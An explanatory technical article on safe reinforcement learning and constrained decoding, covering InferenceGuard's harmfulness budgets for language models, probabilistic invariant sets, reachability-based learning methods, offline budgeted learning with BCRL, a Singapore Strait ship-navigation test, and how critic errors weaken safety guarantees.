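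Text has an advantage over driving because adding a token to an answer has a predictable result. The only randomness is in sampling tokens, and the system can discard a bad continuation before anyone reads it. But an answer can still reach a dead end, from which every likely continuation exceeds the budget. Ji and colleagues found that adding the remaining budget to two rival methods that choose one token at a time didn't help, because the budget had no influence until it ran out, and then it was too late to recover.

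InferenceGuard therefore samples several blocks of tokens and keeps the most promising. When harmfulness scores are available only for complete answers, a small neural network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will be within the budget and how helpful it will be. InferenceGuard heavily penalizes a block if the predicted chance of staying within the budget is 50% or less. The network learns from answers that the language model completed in its usual way, so it estimates the feasible region of that model's own policy. This region can be smaller than the set of partial answers that a more careful continuation could keep within the budget.

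With InferenceGuard and a budget of 10, 91.04% of the answers from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, stayed within the budget. For Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, 100% did, and InferenceGuard also earned the highest reward of all the methods. ARGS, one of the token-by-token methods, kept its answers safe mostly by making them very short.

About one Alpaca answer in eleven exceeded the budget, although the paper proves almost-sure safety. The theorem is about an optimal policy with an infinite penalty, and it requires that policy to have a finite cost. It also assumes that the language model's internal state contains everything needed to predict costs and later states, that costs are bounded and never negative, and that costs and transitions satisfy continuity conditions. The theorem doesn't cover the program, which uses a finite penalty, a learned predictor and a limited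 number of samples.

The system could close much of this gap by replacing every answer over the budget with a short, fixed refusal that the scoring model rates as harmless. Every answer would then meet the budget, but the system would be somewhat less helpful. The refusal would serve the same purpose as the spare plan in a predictive filter.

"Safe" here means that the scoring model gives a low total, so a harmful answer that the model scores as harmless uses none of the budget. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to trick the model to future work. Their budget also covers only one answer at a time, whereas the conversation filter that Bajcsy and Fisac proposed would have to account for what the reader does next.

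### Small risks over many steps

When safety can't be guaranteed, a designer may settle for a high probability of staying safe. It matters whether that probability applies to each step or to the whole run, because small risks accumulate. A system with a 99% chance of staying safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps.

| Safe at each step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
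|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

To be 99% sure of going 100 steps without a violation, a designer needs a risk of about 0.01% per step. If the risk per step never falls below some positive number, however small, a violation is certain eventually.

This is why Eisele and colleagues promise safety only over a finite horizon. They call a state viable if some policy satisfies the constraint for T steps with probability at least 1 − ε. After one step, this guarantee covers only the remaining T − 1 steps, and the new state may not be viable for another T steps.

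The Dyna-SAuR method trains a safety filter inside a learned model of the system. The filter must avoid both failures and regions where the model's predictions are too uncertain. The reward is 1 for each step within these limits and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving them, which ends the run. A run that ends after T steps therefore has a discounted return of about (1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

This value gives a bound on the time to failure, T. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If a state has a value of 98, the average of γᵀ is 0.01, and the bound that Eisele and colleagues derive gives an expected time to failure of at least 458 steps. For any failure within 100 steps, γᵀ is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the chance of such a failure is at most 0.01/0.37, or about 2.7%. Both figures hold only if the value is exact and the learned model is accurate.

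In ten training runs on each task, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the other methods. On a cart that had to balance a pole and reach a goal, it failed at most once per run. On a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it earned about as much reward as a Lagrangian method. A method without a safety mechanism earned more on both tasks. Eisele and colleagues measured these failure counts but did not prove that the learned filter achieves a particular ε on the real system.

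### Sets that renew the promise

A probabilistic controlled invariant set fixes the main weakness of finite-horizon viability. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subset of the constraint set. From each state in the subset, some policy keeps the system in the subset for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system is still there after N steps, the same guarantee applies again. With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, the system can be kept in the subset for ten such periods, or 1,000 steps, with probability at least 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%. The guaranteed probability still falls, but by 1% every hundred steps instead of 1% every step.

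A version of the deletion method finds the largest such set. Each round deletes the states from which no policy can stay in the current set for N steps with the required probability. This requires the transition probabilities, which Hashimoto and colleagues assume are unknown but a linear function of known features of the state and action. Their program can then use recorded transitions to estimate the chance of staying in a set, and it subtracts a margin for statistical error. For a set chosen in advance, the states that pass this test meet the requirement with confidence η.

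This confidence does not carry over to a set that the program found by searching the same data, because the search may favour states that look safe by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect fresh data and test the set again. The probability that this test approves a set that fails the definition is at most 1 − η. Even with a valid set, there is a separate risk ε that a run leaves it within N steps. The risk of approving at least one invalid set grows with the number of updates. With η = 0.95 and fresh data for each of 20 updates, the chance that no test makes this mistake is only guaranteed to be at least about 36%.

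One experiment used the set as a shield for a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill and must stay within limits on position and speed. Two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, were each trained 30 times for 4,000 steps.

| Algorithm | Shield | Training runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | off | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN | on | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
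| SARSA | off | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA | on | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield prevented every violation, but SARSA succeeded less often with it, probably because the car needs risky moves near the edge of the set to gain enough speed. These results are much better than a per-step guarantee would suggest, since at 99% per step, a run of 4,000 safe steps would be practically impossible. But the simulated car moves without noise, so the experiment tests whether the shield can learn the limits of a predictable system, not how well the probabilities hold when the system itself is random.

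## How well do safe sets learned from data hold up?

Most of the guarantees so far assume exact values, which a computer can find only for small systems with known dynamics. For larger systems, a neural network called a critic has to estimate the values from experience. Learning is also difficult because the agent usually has to find the safe set and the policy at the same time, and each depends on the other.

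### The region and the policy depend on each other

A learner must determine which next states can be kept safe before it can decide which actions to allow. If it evaluates states using its current policy, it finds only that policy's feasible region, which may be tiny. For example, if an untrained policy always holds the whole-number car's speed, its feasible region contains only stopped cars. A car at speed 2 cannot stop in one step, so a learner that allowed only actions leading into this region would allow that car no action, and would never learn that braking twice works. Every change to the policy also changes the region, so the critic is always slightly out of date.

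One solution is to learn the safest policy first and ignore reward. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier work on reachability in reinforcement learning went no further than this and produced policies that only stayed safe. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers tried three methods for learning safety and reward together.

### A multiplier for each state

Yu and colleagues' method, published in 2022, trains one critic for reward, one for the safety value V_h^π of the current policy, the policy itself, and a network that gives each state s a multiplier λ(s) ≥ 0. The policy maximises the average of

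V^π(s) − λ(s) V_h^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward. As in Ma and colleagues' method for budgets, the multiplier rises in states from which the policy breaks the constraint and falls in the others.

The method handles the circularity by training its parts at different speeds. The critics learn fastest, so their estimates are nearly accurate for the current policy before it changes much. The multipliers learn slowest, so they adjust to a policy that has nearly settled. Yu and colleagues prove that, with suitable learning rates, the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the networks vary smoothly with their parameters, and that some policy is safe from every starting state where staying safe is possible. They acknowledge that these conditions may be too strict for practical problems.

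In a dead end, the multiplier would grow forever, so the program caps it at a large number. At the cap, the safety term outweighs the reward, so the policy minimizes the worst violation.

Any guarantee also depends on which states training starts from. If they cover the whole persistent safety set, any policy that satisfies the constraint from all the safe starting states has that whole set as its feasible region. If training always starts in one small part of the set, the guarantee doesn't extend to the rest.

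Yu and colleagues tested their method on a point that moves along a line and can change its velocity by at most 0.5 per second. Its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. At velocity 2, for example, it needs 4 units to stop, so it must be at position 1 or lower. The learned region closely matched the safe set that a numerical solver computed. In a second test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted height range. The final policy tracked the circle as far as it could without leaving that range, while a version with a hand-designed barrier function stayed safe by flying horizontally.

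The method is safe only once training has converged. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks the constraint more often early in training, because it explores the edge of the feasible region. Their critic also uses the discounted safety equation, and even the exact solution to that equation classifies some states as safe when a violation is unavoidable from them.

### When the outcome is partly luck

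Yu and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics. On a road that may be icy, the same policy can be safe on one run and crash on the next, so not every state is simply feasible or infeasible. RESPO (Ganai and colleagues, 2023) estimates the probability that the policy will ever break the constraint from a given state, and uses it to weight two objectives. The policy mainly pursues reward, with a penalty for violations, when this probability is low, and mainly reduces the discounted sum of violations when it is high.

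For the car that is 80 m from the wall with a 1% chance of ice, full braking lowers the probability of a violation to 0.01, so the reward objective keeps 99% of its weight. At 60 m the probability is 1, and only violations count. This is a sensible way to learn in a random environment, but it gives a rare catastrophe little weight, so the penalty on violations has to be large enough to compensate.

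### Growing the region from the inside

Feasible Policy Iteration, also from 2023, gives the learner different goals inside and outside its current region. Each round has three steps.

1. Estimate the reward that the current policy will earn.
2. Find the policy's feasible region. Yang and colleagues do this with a feasibility function, which is zero inside the region and positive outside. One example is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation.
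3. Improve the policy. Inside the region, choose the action with the best reward among those that lead back into the region. Outside, choose the action that leads to the lowest value of the feasibility function.

With exact values, the region can't shrink. From a state in the old region, the new policy always moves to another state in the old region, so it stays safe forever. The region can grow, because the new policy now enters it from any outside state where some action leads into it.

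The car that always holds its speed shows how this works. In the first round, the region contains only stopped cars. Braking from speed 1 leads into it, so the region expands to include all cars at speed 1 that haven't passed the wall. It includes cars at speed 2 with at least 1 unit of room by the end of the second round at the latest, and the state (6, 4) by the end of the fourth. Reward improves as the region grows. For example, a parked car with room ahead may start to move only once the region includes speed 1.

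Feasible Policy Iteration grows a safe region, whereas the deletion method starts with too many states and removes the bad ones. Stopping Feasible Policy Iteration early leaves a region that is too small but still safe, with a policy that keeps the system in it. Yang and colleagues prove that the largest error in the feasibility function falls to at most γ times its previous value in each round, and that reward can improve from the first round, before the region finishes growing.

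The three methods differ most in states with no safe action.

| Method | What the policy does in a dead end |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (multipliers) | Makes the worst violation as small as possible |
| Ganai and colleagues (RESPO) | Makes the discounted sum of violations as small as possible |
| Yang and colleagues (with γᴺ) | Delays the first violation as long as possible |

These goals can conflict. If a driver can either hit a barrier gently in three seconds or hit it hard in four, the third method picks the harder crash.

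The exact argument no longer applies to the neural version of Feasible Policy Iteration, because Yang and colleagues have to treat every state with a value below 0.1 as feasible. They justify this for systems in which avoiding a violation for long enough means avoiding it forever. The car meets this condition if it has a top speed.

Feasible Policy Iteration broke no constraints on four tasks (car following, lane keeping, a pendulum and a drone) when started from a grid of states known to be safe. Judging by the percentages reported for the other methods, each task probably had 15 to 24 starting points, which would mean no violations in 45 to 72 runs per task over three training repetitions. One of the other methods broke the constraint in every lane-keeping run, and another did so in every drone run. The best of them, a Lagrangian method, broke it only on the drone task, in about 9% of runs.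 On robot navigation with many more sensor inputs, Feasible Policy Iteration had close to zero violations, but not zero.

Later work found that as a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations, which leaves the critic with fewer examples from which to learn where the boundary lies. Yang, Teh and colleagues call this the safety paradox in their 2026 paper. They add a second policy to find violations close to the first policy's behavior. This works in a simulator, but deliberately seeking violations with a real car would be dangerous.

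### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning avoids dangerous exploration by learning from a fixed set of recorded transitions. Because the agent doesn't try actions during training, the critic's errors about actions missing from the records go uncorrected.

Learning from recorded data also allows a cleaner way to avoid the circularity between the safe set and the policy. FISOR (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates V_h* for the best possible policy directly from the data, which, as Brahmanage and Kumar note, makes the safe set independent of the policy being learned. FISOR then rewards the policy for good returns inside the set and for lower risk outside it. Feasible Policy Iteration does much the same, but its boundary moves with the policy. FAWAC (Koirala and colleagues) still uses the current policy's cost. It imitates recorded actions and gives less weight to those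 that raise future cost.

FISOR handles only hard constraints. Brahmanage and Kumar extend the idea to budgets in a method called BCRL, which has three steps.

1. *Learn the cost critic alone.* The networks estimate V_C* and Q_C* from the recorded costs and ignore reward.
2. *Attach budgets to the data.* For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, the program draws a random budget δ between Q_C(s, a) and the largest possible budget. It then computes the next budget δ′ with the soft or the direct update.
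3. *Learn reward.* An ordinary offline algorithm learns from the enlarged records, in which each state includes its budget. The policy imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that earn more than usual.

The ship at junction A shows why the second step restricts the policy. The detour needs a budget of 2.8 and the channel needs 4, so the program never pairs the channel with a budget below 4. If a policy trained on these records is given a budget of 3, its only training examples for that budget are ships taking the detour. The program keeps every recorded action, because each one fits some budget.

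The first step needs the smallest cost over all actions, but including actions outside the data would mean relying on guessed costs. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use implicit Q-learning, which replaces the minimum with an average of the recorded actions' costs, weighted toward the lower ones. Costs above the estimate get weight τ, which is set below 0.5, and costs below it get weight 1 − τ. If half the recorded ships at A took each route, the estimate is 3.04 with τ = 0.2 and 3.28 with τ = 0.4, compared with a true minimum of 2.8.

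The estimate with τ = 0.2 rises to about 3.63 if nine ships in ten took the channel, and to 4 if all of them did. The learned set is therefore too small when the data lack good behaviour, which reduces reward but not safety. Data that lack bad luck make the set too large, which does reduce safety. For example, if no recorded ship met fog on the detour, the critic assigns no cost to fog.

### Results on 38 benchmark tasks

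Brahmanage and Kumar compared the soft update with the exact optimum in the grid world described earlier, but the planner there knew the dynamics, so this didn't test a learned critic. Their main test of learning uses the 38 tasks of a standard offline benchmark, in which simulated robots reach goals among hazards or keep to speed limits, and simulated cars drive in traffic. For each task, they trained with three random seeds and ran 20 episodes per seed at each of three cost budgets, for a total of 180 episodes. They divided each cost by its budget, so a policy with a mean above 1 was over budget on average.

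The competing methods include three from 2025. CAPS learns several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget. LSPC trains a generative model of the most cautious behaviour in the data, then optimises reward within that behaviour. CCAC trains a similar model that takes the budget as an input. CDT, from 2023, predicts actions with a sequence model. The simplest method imitates only the recorded runs that met the budget and must be retrained for each budget.

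| Method | Tasks with mean cost within budget | Reward, Safety Gym | Reward, Bullet Gym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 38 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| CAPS | 34 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Imitating safe runs | 31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| CCAC | 22 | 0.41 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| LSPC | 20 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

BCRL was the only method that stayed within budget on every task, and it trained in minutes rather than hours. In the driving tasks (MetaDrive), its reward was far higher than that of the other methods that stayed within budget on average. In Safety Gym, it did only slightly better than simple imitation of safe runs, and on one task its reward was −0.20 on the benchmark's scale.

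The costs varied widely. On PointButton1, where a robot has to press the right button, the mean was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs cannot be negative, a spread this wide means at least one of the averaged results must have been more than five times its budget, which a constraint on the average permits.

The "38 of 38" result makes even the averages look more certain than they are. If the 180 episodes on PointButton1 were independent, the true mean could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.1. Averaging over three budgets can also hide a failure at the smallest one. A policy that always incurred a cost of 30 would exceed a budget of 20, but its average ratio of cost to budget over budgets of 20, 40 and 80 would be 0.875, which counts as safe.

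The ranking also depends on how one picks the final policy. LSPC's designers tested their policy in the simulator every 20,000 steps and reported the best version. When Brahmanage and Kumar selected policies this way for both methods, LSPC came within budget on 37 tasks and reached 1.01 on the other. But the selected policies came from runs of a million training steps, five to ten times as long as in the main comparison, so longer training may explain part of the improvement. The main comparison is also fairer because someone who has only recorded data can't select a policy by testing it in a simulator.

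### Ships in the Singapore Strait

The ship test used about 125,000 voyages of tankers and cargo ships, recorded over two years. Every ten seconds, the agent sees the recent positions of its own ship and the ten nearest others, and chooses a change of position and heading. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and, as before, a cost of 1 for each step within 555 m of another vessel. Brahmanage and Kumar tested it in the most crowded fifth of the scenarios.

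| Controller | Time steps close to another vessel | Voyages that reached the goal | Average distance from the captain's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

Ships steered by BCRL spent somewhat less time near other vessels than the captains' ships did, and they reached the goal more often than ships steered by any of the three other methods. Those methods led to fewer close encounters, but often because their ships sailed somewhere other than the goal. CCAC's ships never reached the goal and travelled at over 21 m/s, nearly five times the captains' average speed.

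Neither BCRL nor the captains clearly did better in the comparison. The captains always reached the goal because the recorded voyage defines it, while BCRL missed it in one voyage out of eight. The other ships in the simulation replayed their recorded routes and did not react to the agent, whereas real captains could have moved out of its way. Brahmanage and Kumar also note that a close encounter doesn't mean a collision was near. The result is evidence that the method can learn reasonable routes from real records, but it provides little evidence about collisions.

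### What an inexact critic does to the guarantees

With exact values, an admissible action always leads to a state with another admissible action. A single error can break this guarantee. Suppose the critic's values are correct for every state of the whole-number car except (5, 4), where its value is −0.5 instead of +1. At (9, 4) the driver may hold the speed, because the next state appears safe. At (5, 4) the critic correctly rates all three actions as unsafe, but the car can no longer stop in time.

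Rejecting a safe state does less harm at first than accepting an unsafe one. If the critic wrongly rejects (5, 0), a parked car with 5 units of room, the driver only avoids stopping there.

Training and control also tend to favour actions that the critic wrongly accepts as safe. A policy that maximises reward chooses the highest-reward action among those the critic accepts, and a wrongly accepted action often earns high reward. For example, driving fast earns reward until the car crashes. Taking the minimum over cost estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose ten actions each have a true future cost of 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The lowest of the ten estimates is then too low in 99.9% of cases.

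For budgets, the proof of the soft update gives a way to measure the damage. With a learned critic, the cost of a step plus the discounted average of the next budgets no longer equals the present budget exactly. The difference is

e(s, a) = c(s, a) + γE[V_C(s′)] − Q_C(s, a),

the amount by which the learned values fail their own Bellman equation. Suppose this error never exceeds ε, the learned costs are never negative, and the policy takes only actions that the critic accepts. Adding up the steps then shows that the expected cost is at most δ_init + ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows an overspend of 1, and an error of 0.1 allows 10, which would double a budget of 10. The individual values may be far off as long as they agree with one another, but small inconsistencies in one direction add up over a long run.

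BCRL's own results suggest such inconsistency. The soft and direct updates are identical when the dynamics are deterministic and the critic is exact. In the driving tasks, which Brahmanage and Kumar describe as deterministic, the direct version earned 0.69 on average and the soft version 0.48, and both stayed within budget. The gap most likely comes from critic error, though differences between training runs may account for part of it.

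Their appendix tests critic error directly by stopping the cost critic's training early. The table gives the mean cost relative to the budget.

| Task | 20% of training | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
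| HopperVelocity | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

On CarCircle2, a half-trained critic led to more than three times the permitted cost, and on CarCircle1 the policy was still well above the limit after 80% of the training. Brahmanage and Kumar call the effect minor, which is fair for the last four tasks but not for these two. A user could not tell from the recorded data that a critic was undertrained.

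The choice of settings matters as much. In six of the eight tasks tested, the cost fell steadily as τ rose from 0.2 to 0.4, as expected, since a larger τ raises the estimate of future cost and so makes the policy more cautious. But in BallRun, where a ball has to run fast within limits, the cost rose from 0.07 to 3.79 times the budget. Raising the corresponding setting for the reward critic from 0.5 to 0.6 also increased the cost there, from 0.07 to 3.30. The paper uses different settings for each of the three families of tasks. A shipping company with only its records would have no safe way to find out which setting works.

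Brahmanage and Kumar also check whether the learned set is too small. They count the share of recorded state-action pairs that the critic accepts at each budget. It accepts nearly all of them in most tasks at budgets of 15 or more, and 99% in two tasks at a budget of 5. They conclude that the set isn't overly cautious. However, a critic that underestimated every cost would do even better on this measure. Measuring how much of the true set the critic has learned, and how much it has wrongly added, requires knowing the true set, as in Yu and colleagues' test with the moving point.

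BCRL's theorem also assumes that the policy takes only admissible actions, but the program never compares Q_C with the budget while it runs. It gives the budget to the policy network and relies on the network to imitate its training data. Brahmanage and Kumar report that they needed no extra penalty to make this work. A check at each step would take little compute, but it would use the same critic and so would miss the same errors.

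### Checking and repairing a learned set

A designer doesn't have to trust the training to trust its result. Whatever produced a learned set, it is safe to use if it passes two tests:

- every state in the set satisfies the constraint, and
- every state in the set has an action whose possible next states all lie in the set.

These are the conditions for a controlled invariant subset of the constraint set. They require the critic's boundary between safe and unsafe states to be accurate, but its numerical values need not be.

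The tests require a model of the dynamics and have to cover every state in the set. A program can't check continuous states one by one, so Kresse and colleagues, in their 2026 work on repairing learned controllers, check whole regions at once with the cautious boxes described earlier. This ensures that an unsafe controller can't pass. The certificate covers the modelled dynamics, the starting region and the number of steps that the program examined. Extending it to all later steps would require the last box to lie inside a set already known to be controlled invariant, just as a short plan needs a safe place to end.

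If a learned set fails, the deletion method can repair it. The designer removes any states that break the constraint, then starts the method from the remaining states instead of from the whole constraint set. For a finite set, the earlier proof shows that the result is the largest controlled invariant subset of the learned set.

Repair removes states that the critic wrongly includes, but when the critic wrongly leaves out a safe state, repair can delete other safe states too. If the learned set wrongly contains (5, 4), the first round deletes it, since all three actions lead to states outside the set, and no safe state is lost. If the critic wrongly leaves out (3, 3), the program also deletes (6, 4), because the car there can stay safe only by braking to (3, 3). It then deletes (10, 5), which depends on (6, 4), then (15, 6), and so on, even though these states are all safe. A designer who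 plans to repair the set should therefore prefer a critic that includes slightly too many states, although the same critic would be dangerous without repair.

Kresse and colleagues repair the controller instead of the set. They use the safety game described earlier to replace only the actions that fail the check, which keeps the rest of the learned policy. As usual, the computation needed for the search grows with the number of variables and steps.

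Without a model, a tester can rely only on statistical tests. To show with 95% confidence that a policy breaks a hard constraint in at most one run in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a violation. The runs have to be new, for the same reason that Hashimoto and colleagues tested their set on fresh data. The result holds only for the conditions of the test, so if the traffic in the strait changes, the tester needs another 3,000 runs.

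A system with a good model can instead check the learned set while the controller runs, which takes less computation. Before the car at (9, 4) holds its speed, which would take it to (5, 4), a backup-plan filter simulates braking from (5, 4), finds that the car would crash and rejects the action, even though the critic accepts it. The filter checks only the states the car is about to enter, so it can protect systems whose full set is far too large to verify.
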